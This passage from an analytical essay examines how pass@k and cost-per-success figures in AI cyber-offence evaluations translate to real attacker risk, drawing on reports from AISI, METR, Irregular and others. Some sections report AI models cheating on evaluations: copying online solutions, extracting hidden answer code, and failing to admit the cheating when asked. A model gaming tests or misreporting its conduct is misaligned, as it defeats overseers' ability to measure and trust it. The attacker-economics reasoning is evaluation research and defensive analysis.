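| Informal manual inspection | about 42% |

Some of the answers that avoided the refusal phrases were incoherent text that repeated words from the request.

The keyword scorer had reported no successes for this model with one answer per request, so the problem would have been easy to miss. If 5% of answers lacked a refusal phrase, an evaluator would expect only two or three hits from 50 single answers. With 100 answers per request, 99.4% of requests would have at least one hit. Checking the scorer on single attempts therefore may not show whether it is reliable for pass@100.

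Scorer errors caused only part of the increase. The language model's count also rose, from zero with one answer to 50% with 100, and manual inspection gave roughly the same result. The manual figure is rough because it relies on one author's subjective judgment.

An evaluator who knows the scorer's error rates can correct for them. If the scorer accepts every correct attempt and a fraction f of incorrect ones, the share it accepts is p + (1 − p) × f, where p is the true success rate. Suppose it accepts 2% of all attempts, which gives an uncorrected pass@100 of 87%. If f is 1%, then p is also about 1% and the true pass@100 is 64%. If f is 2%, the model may never have succeeded. When the success rate is low, the accuracy of pass@k for large k is limited by how accurately the evaluator knows f.

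Scorers also reject correct attempts, which makes a model look safer than it is. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the benchmark lists as correct. On 35 of 122 problems, at least one of those solutions failed. Extra attempts can sometimes get around such errors, for example when a problem has several valid outputs and the tests accept only one, but they can't make up for a wrong answer key. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on only one of the school maths problems, and the key's answer to that problem was wrong.

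A scorer may also accept an attempt that reached the right result by forbidden means. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how a model may find the solution somewhere it shouldn't have looked or exploit a flaw in the scoring program. In CAISI's logs, at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench succeeded through cheating. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 used a solution from the internet, one in which OpenAI's o3 did, and none for the other models it tested.

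A rate of 0.3% hardly affects pass@1. But if it applied to every attempt at a task, a model that couldn't otherwise solve it would have a 26% chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts. The cases were concentrated in two models, so the effect on those models could be larger.

The problem has since become much bigger. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

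| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but it does not regard any of the three estimates as robust.

In a dangerous capability test, how a run should be scored when the model cheats depends on how it cheated. Copying an answer key should count as a failure, because a real target has no answer key and the copying is no evidence of what an attacker could do. Breaking into the scoring system, like the Hugging Face break-in, may itself be evidence of cyber skill, and an evaluator who records only a failure would lose that evidence.

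Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. CyberScoop reports that AISI tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on capture-the-flag tasks and found that all of them tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often left it out of their written reasoning.

Reading the transcripts of accepted attempts takes more work, but it is often feasible for the hardest tasks because few attempts are accepted. An evaluator who records two successes in 200 attempts needs to read only two transcripts to rule out false positives. To find correct attempts that the scorer rejected, they would have to read the other 198.

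## Whether the attacker can try again

An attacker who can recognise a success may still not be able to try again. Someone guessing the password of an online account may find that it locks after a few wrong guesses, and then more computing power doesn't help. Someone guessing the password of an encrypted file on their own computer can continue for as long as they like, because wrong guesses don't change the file.

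The online account is a stateful target, meaning that a failed attempt changes it. The file is resettable, since the attacker can always return to the starting point. In their study of cyberattack agents, Wei and colleagues set k to 1 for stateful targets and use larger values for resettable ones.

Setting k to 1 is right when the first failure ends the attack, for example because it crashes a server and the administrators investigate. It is too strict for many other stateful targets. An account that locks after the third wrong guess allows three attempts, so pass@3 is the better measure. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, pass@3 is 14.3%.

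Tests almost always use targets that can be reset, because a fair comparison requires each attempt to start from the same conditions. *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests the cyber skills of AI models, resets even physical phones and routers. But an attacker can't restore a stranger's phone after a failed attempt, so a pass@k from such a test may be based on repeated attempts that nobody could make on the real target.

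The attacker can, however, buy the same model of phone and practise on it. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success. A hundred attempts on the copy will almost certainly (99.4%) produce at least one attack that works. If such an attack also works on the real phone 60% of the time, the attacker's chance with a single real attempt rises from 5% to about 60%. Wei and colleagues likewise expect attackers to improve their agents in advance when they have only one chance. Practising is easier for an attack on a phone than for one on a company's internal network, which an outsider can't easily copy.

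### The chance of success before detection

Many failures fall between these extremes, because the defenders may or may not notice them. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. If an attempt fails, the defenders detect it with probability d and end the attack. Otherwise, the attacker can try again under the same conditions.

Let S be the attacker's overall chance of success. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p) × (1 − d) it fails unnoticed, and the attacker is back at the start with the same chance S. So

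S = p + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × S

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Chance that the defenders detect a failure (d) | Overall success if p = 1% | Overall success if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 20.8% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 51.3% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 84.0% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

If the defenders notice every failure, the attacker's chance of success is pass@1. If they never notice a failure, it is the limit of pass@k as k grows. The detection rate d determines where the chance falls between these two values. For a task with a p of 5%, a d of 20% gives a result far from both.

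The formula is the same as the one for the share of accepted attempts that are correct, with d in place of the verifier's false positive rate f. In both cases the attacker keeps trying until a real success or a particular kind of mistake occurs, and the formula gives the chance that the success comes first.

Detection in effect gives the attacker a random number of attempts. If d is 20%, an attacker who kept failing would last five attempts on average, and pass@5 is 22.6%, close to the correct 20.8%. Using pass@k with the average number of attempts becomes less accurate as detection becomes rarer. If d is 5%, the average is twenty attempts, but pass@20 is 64.2% and the correct figure is 51.3%. Some attackers are caught after two or three failures, and the extra attempts that others get don't make up for this, because each additional attempt adds less to the chance of success than the one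 before.

The formula assumes that p and d stay constant and that detection always ends the attack, but defenders may need hours to respond to an alarm, or the attacker may return from another address. The formula also ignores attacks that would have succeeded if the defenders hadn't stopped them partway. This omission hardly matters for a password guess but matters a great deal for an attack that lasts all day.

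### One attempt at each of many targets

An attacker who doesn't care which victim they hit can try each of many targets once. If p is 5% for each of 100 targets and the outcomes are independent, the attacker has a 99.4% chance of at least one success and will succeed five times on average. This is true even if every failed attempt is detected. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) lists the ability to attack many victims at once among the reasons criminals might adopt AI, and argues that a capability score alone leaves out such factors.

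The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^100, the same as pass@100 for a single target. But the two attackers' chances are very different when some targets are harder than others. In the earlier example, a model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. An attacker who has to stay with one randomly chosen task has a 10% chance of success, however many attempts they make. The chance rises to 99.997% if the attacker can instead make one attempt at each of 100 tasks drawn at random from a large set.

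The average number of successes is the number of targets multiplied by pass@1. For an attacker with many possible victims, pass@1 is therefore the useful measure, as long as the test tasks resemble the real targets. Even a pass@1 of 1% would mean about 100 successes among 10,000 targets.

Real outcomes are less independent than this. Many companies run the same software, so hundreds of them may share a weakness, and one update may fix it for all of them. Defenders also warn each other about attacks.

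Attackers may also be limited by something other than the number of attempts. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another group's phishing count fell suddenly that March, and the group attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails probably wasn't what limited phishing. Their inference is reasonable for 2023, but the data from that year are weak evidence about current agents, which can carry out much more of an attack than the writing.

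### Retrying one step or the whole chain

Most cyberattacks have several steps, and a failure hurts the attacker's chances much more if the attacker has to start over from the first step. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The attacker has a 3.1% chance of completing all five in one try, and three tries at the whole attack raise that to only 9.1%.

If the attacker can instead try each step up to three times, they complete any one step with probability 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%, and all five with probability 0.875^5, or 51.3%. This takes little extra effort, since an attacker who retries individual steps makes about 6.8 step attempts in total on average, compared with 5.6 for one who restarts the chain up to twice. An attacker who had to start over after every failure would need 23 tries at the whole chain to reach the same chance of success.

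An attacker who can resume at the failed step still has an advantage when defenders can detect failures. If the defenders notice 20% of failed steps and end the attack when they do, this attacker completes the chain 40.2% of the time, compared with 13.9% for one who has to start over.

An agent that gets an error message can correct its command and continue, so a single attempt may already include dozens of retries at individual steps. When nobody in the test reacts to failed commands, pass@1 describes an attacker who can fail unnoticed many times within one attempt. It can therefore overstate what the same agent would achieve against a stateful target.

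Fresh attempts also discard useful work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared one long run with ten separate runs that each had a tenth of the token budget. Across six models, the ten short runs raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, from 41.7% to 60.6%. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the model repairs software and its changes persist throughout a run, the gain was only from 67.3% to 70.1%. (McFadyen and colleagues call tasks of the second kind stateful, but the evaluator can still reset them between runs.)

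Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. On a set of only 12 advanced maths problems, three of them solved more with one long run than with ten short ones. The comparison didn't include cyber tasks, but it suggests that independent restarts are a poor use of a limited budget when an attack depends on steps the agent has already completed.

### Attempts that learn from earlier failures

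Pass@k assumes independent attempts, but a real attacker can learn from a failure. Suppose the chance that an attempt succeeds, p, starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points after each failure. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is then 56.4%, compared with 22.6% if p stayed at 5%. Defenders can also learn from each failure and close some of the weaknesses. If this halves p each time, starting from 5%, the attacker's overall chance of success stays below 10% no matter how many attempts they make.

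Telling a model only that its answer was wrong can help it on later attempts. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers within a run and, in half of the runs, told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions raised the score by 25.2 percentage points with this information and by 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they raised it by 16.0 points with the information and 12.7 without it. The information made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

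Wei and colleagues tested learning of this kind on cyber tasks. Their agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They gave it three sets of capture-the-flag tasks: 200 tasks from a university competition, Cybench, and InterCode, which comes from a competition for high school students. By default the agent made 12 attempts at each task, with up to 20 rounds of commands per attempt.

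More attempts and more rounds both raised the success rate, with diminishing returns. The agent often got stuck repeating one command, which extra rounds did little to fix.

Wei and colleagues made their main comparison on 36 InterCode tasks, where the agent's average pass@1 was 0.58. They then asked how far an attacker could improve the agent without help from an expert or a stronger model. The gain of more than 40% mentioned earlier raised its score to above 0.81. This took eight hours on a single high-end graphics processor and cost under $36 by their estimate.

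The most effective approach let each attempt draw on what had gone wrong in earlier ones. It solved more tasks than the same number of independent attempts, with few additional resources. An attacker who learns between attempts can therefore achieve more in k attempts than pass@k indicates, and an evaluator who makes only independent attempts will underestimate that attacker. *Claw-Eval* nevertheless treats pass@k as an upper bound on a model's performance.

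Part of the gain comes from a change of measure, because the baseline counts a single attempt and the improved score counts a success in any of several. Some of the gain may also be luck, because Wei and colleagues chose the best setting for each approach by its score on the same 36 tasks, where one task is worth 2.8 percentage points.

Wei and colleagues compared only pass@1 against stateful targets, where a small amount of computing helped less. The attacker has to prepare in advance, which takes more computing. Additional training on similar tasks raised the agent's pass@1, but when they continued the training for longer, pass@k fell at larger k, as it sometimes does after reinforcement learning.

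Current models are far stronger than the one in this experiment and may gain less from repeated attempts. On two of the five benchmarks in the study by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models tended to benefit less from resubmitting answers because they solved more tasks the first time.

### Tests with active defenders

A common objection to cyber evaluations is that nobody defends the simulated networks, so the evaluator measures p when d is zero. AISI acknowledged this when Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones". The institute couldn't say from the result whether the model could attack well-defended systems, and it planned to build networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions.

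AISI's hardest simulated network so far, Zero Energy, only partly addresses this. It has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

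The machines had automated protection against malicious software. But no security team watched the network and no person or AI responded to incidents, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A configuration error also gave the models an easier starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

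When a model succeeds in every run, the number of attempts hardly matters, and the main question is whether defenders would notice the attack before it finished. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If a security team had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour, the faster model would finish unnoticed about 45% of the time and the slower one about 11%, although both have the same perfect score.

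AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This fairly describes the models' skill, since better tools or a larger budget could improve the results. But the success rate could be lower in attacks on a network with active defenders.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 attack four simulated networks, first with no defender and then with a defending agent based on the same model. The defender had administrator access and, on the last two networks in the table, a 30-minute head start.

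| Network | Undefended | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 flags with one machine defended, 0 with all defended |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 flags with one machine defended, 0 with all defended |
| Technology company | 11 of 13 machines in about 4 hours | 6 of 13 machines in about 12 hours |
| Health provider and government agency | 16 machines in about 48 hours over several sessions | 0 machines in about 7 hours |

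The zeros on the first two networks are due mostly to firewall settings rather than detection. The defenders set the firewalls to refuse traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. A company couldn't do this if its customers needed those servers.

On the fourth network, the defender did detect the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked them 16 minutes later. However, without a defender, the attacker had needed several sessions and took only three machines in the first, so a single seven-hour session is not an equal test. A weaker model defending the same network put its firewall rules in the wrong place, but the attacker still made no progress, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and other protections.

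The attacker won on the technology company's network. The defender changed the passwords of the user accounts but left the factory password on the monitoring system, where the attacker found the new passwords in the logs. The defence seems to have slowed the attack. The attacker took 6 machines, compared with 11 in an undefended session, but this is weak evidence that the defence limited the damage, because the attacker also took 6 in another undefended session, during which some machines crashed.

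Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran most of these combinations only once, and some of the researchers work for the company that supplied the last two networks. Their results show that a defender can change the outcome completely, but there are too few runs to estimate d.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCyberRange*, tested more systems on eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. Some of these networks contain honeypots, which are decoys that no legitimate user would touch, or a monitoring operator who reacts to suspicious behavior. The best system, which used GPT-5.5, solved 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. The agents triggered honeypots and left warning signs for defenders, but the paper's main scores are success rates, which alone don't show how many times an attacker could fail and still try again.

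Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* also includes monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, but the company acknowledges that it hasn't fully explored how different ways of sampling affect the results. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) sets AI attackers that imitate known hacking groups against an AI defender. It comes closer to measuring detection because it records the time from the attacker's first observable action to the defender's first detection.

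An evaluator could estimate the chance of success before detection without making extra attempts, by recording which failures set off an alarm. If 100 attempts produce 5 successes and 95 failures, and 19 of the failures set off an alarm, the estimate is 5 / (5 + 19), or 20.8%. The calculation leaves out the other 76 failures because their only consequence is that the attacker has to try again.

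## What a success costs

An attacker who can recognise a success and try again still pays for every attempt, so the cost of a success depends on the price of each attempt as well as the success rate. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a success costs $10 on average when each attempt costs $0.10, and $10,000 when each costs $100.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. The company argues that readers interpret a low success rate as a lack of skill because that is what repeated failure usually means in a person. A model may have the skill but show it only occasionally, in which case the main obstacle is the cost of running it enough times.

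The measure follows from the probability of success. Suppose an attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability p, and let E be the attacker's expected spending up to the first success. The attacker pays for one attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails and they are back where they started, so

E = C + (1 − p) × E

and solving for E gives

E = C / p

C is the average cost per attempt, counting both successes and failures, so the formula holds even if failures cost more. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) had already derived the same ratio for language models in general, from the fact that a first success takes 1/p attempts on average. They compare it with a human expert's fee, since nobody would pay more than that to get the same result from a model.

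Irregular gives two examples from its cyber tasks, both with the same unnamed model. In one, the agent has to exploit a misused encryption scheme, and in the other it has to move through a network and exploit a publicly known flaw.

| Task | Success rate | Average cost of an attempt | Average cost of a successful attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
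| Network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The model succeeds more than twice as often on the network task, but a success there costs over four times as much, partly because Irregular allowed up to 1,000 rounds per attempt on the network task and only 100 on the encryption task. Successful attempts are cheaper than average because the agent stops when it reaches the goal, while many failed attempts continue until they reach the round limit.

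Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat a task with a low success rate as "practically solved" if the cost per success is manageable. This is reasonable when an attacker can check results and retry as often as they like, because cost is then the only constraint.

### What the average hides

An attacker with $224 can afford about 59 attempts at the encryption task, which give a 64% chance of at least one success. A 50% chance takes 41 attempts and costs about $160, while a 95% chance takes about 175 attempts and costs about $670. On the network task, a 50% chance costs about $680 and a 95% chance about $2,850. When the probability of success per attempt is small, a 95% chance costs about three times the expected cost per success, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3.

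An evaluator with a particular attacker in mind can convert the attacker's budget into a number of attempts, k, and report pass@k instead of the average. With $1,000, an attacker could make 262 attempts at the encryption task and would have a 98.9% chance of succeeding at least once. The same budget covers only 24 attempts at the network task, which gives a 64% chance.

The cost estimate is also only as certain as the success rate. Irregular gives rates for its two tasks but not counts, and one success in 24 attempts would give 4.16%. If that is the source of the figure, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost of a success, $965 at the 4.16% rate, could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000.

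Averaging over several tasks also hides how much the cost of a success varies between them. In the earlier example, the model made ten attempts at each of four tasks and succeeded ten times on the first, three times on the second, once on the third and never on the fourth. If every attempt cost $5, the evaluator spent $200 on 14 successes, or about $14 each. But a success cost $5 on the first task and $50 on the third, and the $50 spent on the fourth produced no successes.

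The measure can't be calculated when there are no successes, because that would mean dividing by zero. Erol and colleagues treat the cost as infinite when the true p is zero, but an evaluator who has seen only failures doesn't know that p is zero. Irregular therefore asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up, including the cost of tools and of any people who helped the model. This distinguishes a task still unsolved after $10,000 from one abandoned after $2.

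If n attempts all fail, the probability of success per attempt, p, is probably below 3/n, so the expected cost per success is probably more than a third of the money spent. Spending $10,000 without a success therefore suggests an expected cost of at least $3,300, while spending $2 suggests only that it is at least 67 cents, which rules out almost nothing.

Irregular also suggests that a task with no successes probably marks a limit of the model's capability, but this inference depends heavily on how much the evaluator spends. An evaluator who spent only $100 on the encryption task would see no successes 64% of the time, even though the model can solve it.

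### One long attempt or many short ones

An attacker with a fixed sum can spend it on a few long attempts or on many short ones. In the network task, failed attempts cost about $42 on average and successful ones about $7. If every successful attempt finished within $10, stopping all attempts at $10 would have reduced the cost per success from $965 to about $240.

Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at a task with a limit of $50 each, and 20 succeed: two after spending $2, eight after $5, five after $10, three after $20 and two after $50. The evaluator can work out the results for lower limits from the same attempts.

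| Limit per attempt | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2% | $200 | $100 |
| $5 | 10% | $494 | $49 |
| $10 | 15% | $944 | $63 |
| $20 | 18% | $1,794 | $100 |
| $50 | 20% | $4,254 | $213 |

A limit of $2 per attempt cuts off 18 of the 20 attempts that would have succeeded. With a limit of $50, most of the money goes to attempts that will never succeed. Raising the limit from $5 to $10 costs $450 more and adds five successes, at $90 each, while new attempts with a $5 limit produce successes at $49 each. In general, continuing an attempt is worthwhile only while the next dollar is more likely to produce a success there than in a new attempt.

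Short attempts don't help, however, if a task needs a long one. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would probably all have failed, while one attempt of 100 million tokens had a real chance of succeeding.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular published in March 2026, examined the size of the budget. Each organisation tested models released up to November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the earlier part of a transcript so that an agent could keep working after its memory filled up.

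The newer models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow, while older models gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only with a budget between 10 and 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models couldn't solve them. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

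These long attempts cost AISI around $10 each on average and always less than $60. Irregular's costs ranged from under $1 on easier tasks to $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. A full evaluation costs much more because it needs many tasks and several attempts at each. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's capture-the-flag suite would cost $3,550 for one model.

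On difficult tasks, both organisations found that the cost per success first fell and then rose as the budget grew, as the table above shows. AISI attributes the rise to attempts that continue after a fatal mistake or on a problem the model can't solve. The steady gain from each doubling of the budget also makes a rise likely. Suppose each doubling adds five percentage points to the success rate and nearly doubles the cost of an attempt. Going from 5% to 10% then leaves the cost per success about the same, but going from 10% to 15% raises it by about a third.

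AISI recommends finding the budget at which a success is cheapest, to measure capability without overspending. That budget is right for estimating what an attacker would pay, since an attacker would choose it too. It is less suitable for finding out what the model can do at all. In the example above, successes are cheapest with a $5 budget, where the success rate is half what it is at $50. On a mixed set of tasks, the budget with the cheapest successes could also be too small to complete any long task. AISI's later plan, to raise the budget until the model stops solving harder tasks, is a better way to find out what the model can do.

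Too small a token budget also distorts comparisons. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

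The joint study's samples were too small for precise success rates, and its researchers couldn't say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the software around them. The result also may not hold outside cyber. McFadyen and colleagues have since found large differences between fields. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on advanced maths problems, though they tested only 12 problems. On medical questions, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. On capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

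Ten short attempts beat one long one only when the total budget is large enough. The calculated threshold was about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and between 23 and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, where the agent repairs software. Cyberattacks resemble software repair more than exam questions, so an attacker with a small budget probably does better with a single long attempt.

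### Attack and defence compared by cost

Security teams also have budgets, so cost offers a common scale for comparing agents that attack with agents that defend. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested the same models in both roles. The attack test used 39 Cybench tasks, with three attempts at each and a limit of $2.10 per attempt for most models. The defence test used 31 questions from a public competition in which the agent searches a fictional company's logs to investigate a defaced website and a ransomware infection.

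Their cost per solved task on Cybench differs from Irregular's measure. It appears to be the cost of all three rounds of attempts divided by the average number of tasks solved in one round, which makes it three times as high. The last column below gives the same total divided by the number of successful attempts.

| Model and limit per attempt | Success rate | Published cost per solved task | Cost per successful attempt |
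|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, $2.10 | 94.1% | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, $2.10 | 86.4% | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, $0.80 | 76.1% | $1.03 | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, $2.10 | 76.2% | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, $2.10 | 9.4% | $0.42 | $0.14 |

With the lower limit, DeepSeek's successes cost 34 cents each. Raising the limit to $2.10 produced 12 more successes for another $18.45, or $1.54 per additional success. The lower limit is therefore cheaper for an attacker who only wants many successes, but not for one who needs to complete a task that takes longer.

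GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per success because it refused 106 of its 117 attempts, and refusing costs almost nothing. It succeeded in the other 11. When Kassianik and colleagues repeated the test after OpenAI verified their account, the model's success rate was 87.2%, though other conditions may also have changed. A model that refuses most tasks can therefore have a very low cost per success, and readers can detect this only if the success rate and number of refusals are reported too.

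The lower limit for DeepSeek comes from replaying the finished attempts and counting only successes that cost less than $0.80. This is accurate for the agents tested, which didn't know their budget. But METR (2026) points out that an agent may plan differently when it knows how much it can spend. An attacker who tells the agent about a tight limit might therefore get better results than the replay suggests.

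Extra money helped much more with attack than with defence. Allowing Claude Opus 4.8 to spend more than $0.80 per attempt raised its success rate on Cybench by 18.8 percentage points and its score on the defensive questions by 2.6. Doubling DeepSeek's spending limit on the defensive questions from $2.10 to $4.20 made no clear difference. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that an attacking agent uses the money to explore and recover from false starts, while a defending agent often spends it on more searches after it has missed the important clue.

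The models' cost ranking also changed. Claude Opus 4.8 cost nearly three times as much as GPT-5.5 for each success in attack, but less than half as much for each point in defence. This may be partly due to memorisation, because the defensive competition is old and public, and both models earned at least half of the points without access to the logs. The figures also leave out the cost of the analyst who reviews the agent's findings. A captured flag and a competition point are different units, so the figures can't show whether attack is cheaper than defence overall.

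### Objections to a price per success

A published cost soon becomes outdated. Irregular expects that a task costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year. It suggests repeating the tests regularly and reporting the number of tokens, so that readers can apply current prices. Token counts become outdated too, though more slowly. McFadyen and colleagues found that on four of six benchmarks, including the cyber tasks, newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve.

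An old estimate of the cost per success is more likely to be too high than too low. METR cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that a fixed level of capability becomes much cheaper over time, while the best available performance keeps requiring more spending. A developer that relies on an old estimate to show that an attack is unaffordable should expect that conclusion to become false eventually.

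Another objection is that attackers' costs differ from evaluators' costs. A skilled group may have better tools and spend less per success, while a beginner may be unable to build an agent as good as the evaluator's. Irregular replies that evaluators should add a safety margin to their estimates, but doesn't say how large it should be. The margin would have to cover quite different errors, since running the model is only one of an attacker's costs.

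In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, three models from 2025 attacked ten websites built for the test and succeeded on nine, six for less than $1 per success and three for $1 to $10. Seven of the nine were based on real flaws with bounties of $2,000 to $27,500. But the costs per success don't include developing the agent, adapting it to a target or paying a person to supervise it. When the agents had to choose their own targets within a larger domain, they had fewer successes and each cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. In a separate investigation of a real break-in, an agent worked for an hour without finding the cause, which a person then found in about five minutes.

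An evaluator can include some of these costs in C. If someone who earns $30 an hour spends ten minutes checking each attempt at Irregular's encryption task, every attempt costs $5 more and the expected cost per success rises from $224 to $518. For a cheap model with a low success rate, checking the attempts can easily cost more than running the model.

The objection with the least satisfactory answer is that money may hardly matter to an attacker who fears discovery. The formula can include a price for being noticed. Let d again be the chance that defenders detect a failure, and suppose each detection costs the attacker L in lost accounts and equipment but lets them continue. The expected cost per success is then

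(C + (1 − p) × d × L) / p

With d at 5% and L at $1,000, a success on the encryption task costs about $3,100 instead of $224, and nearly all of that is the cost of detection. This calculation suits a criminal who can replace what they lose. A state-backed group attacking one sensitive system may face political consequences or lose its only way in, and no realistic value of L can represent those losses. Irregular accepts that for such attackers, a high chance of success within a few attempts may matter more than cost.

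## How published evaluations count attempts

To work out what a published score means for an attacker, a reader needs to know how many attempts the evaluator made at each task, how the evaluator combined the results into a score, and how much time or money each attempt could use. Developers and government institutes disclose some of this for most tests, but rarely all of it.

### From 3 to 30 attempts

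The number of attempts varied widely in the cyber evaluations that Wei and colleagues compared in 2025. They list k = 3 for the original Cybench study and k = 5 for the university competition tasks. Among reports on new models, they list k = 10 for the UK and US institutes' joint report on OpenAI's o1, k = 12 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and k = 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of these, only the o1 report varied the number of rounds within an attempt, from 1 to 100.

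These choices alone could account for large differences in scores. If p were 5% on every task, the same model would score 14% with k = 3, 40% with k = 10, 46% with k = 12 and 79% with k = 30.

According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI calculated its pass@12 from 16 attempts. Because 16 is close to 12, pass@12 is nearly the same as the share of tasks solved at least once. A task solved once in 16 attempts has an estimated pass@12 of 75%, and a task solved twice has one of 95%.

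A figure of 30 can also be n, the number of attempts made per task, instead of k. In later results, Anthropic made 30 attempts per task on 35 of the 40 Cybench tasks that Zhang and colleagues collected, but reported pass@1. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89%, Sonnet 4.6 96% and Opus 4.6 100%. Opus 4.5's pass@30 could be anywhere from 89%, if it always failed the same four tasks, to almost 100%.

Claude Mythos Preview also scored 100%, with ten attempts per task, but on only 35 of the 40 tasks. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber results in Anthropic's system card for that model, attributes the omission of the other five to limits of the computing infrastructure. The model's score on all 40 could have been anywhere from 87.5% to 100%, so its result isn't directly comparable with scores on the full set.

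### Two system cards from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 show what developers now disclose. In most of their cyber tests, a model has to find flaws in real software or turn known flaws into working attacks. In SRE-Bench, it has to work out how a program functions without the source code. Irregular ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench for OpenAI, and AISI ran "The Last Ones" for Anthropic.

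A dash in the table means the card's text doesn't include the figure. The two ExploitGym scores and Astra's pass@1 on SRE-Bench come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an outside summary of the launch results.

| Model | Test | Tasks | Attempts per task | Limit per attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | ExploitBench | 41 | 5 | – | 100% of milestones, pooled over attempts |
| Astra | ExploitBench with recent flaws | – | – | – | 31.5% |
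| Astra | SEC-Bench Pro | 183 | – | – | 85.4% |
| Astra | ExploitGym | 869 | – | a token limit of unstated size | 42.4% |
| Astra | SRE-Bench | 262 | 4 | – | pass@1 88.0%, pass@4 99.2% |
| Astra | Sandbox Bench | 22 | – | – | 10 solved |
| Astra | FrontierCyber | 226 | – | – | 86 solved |
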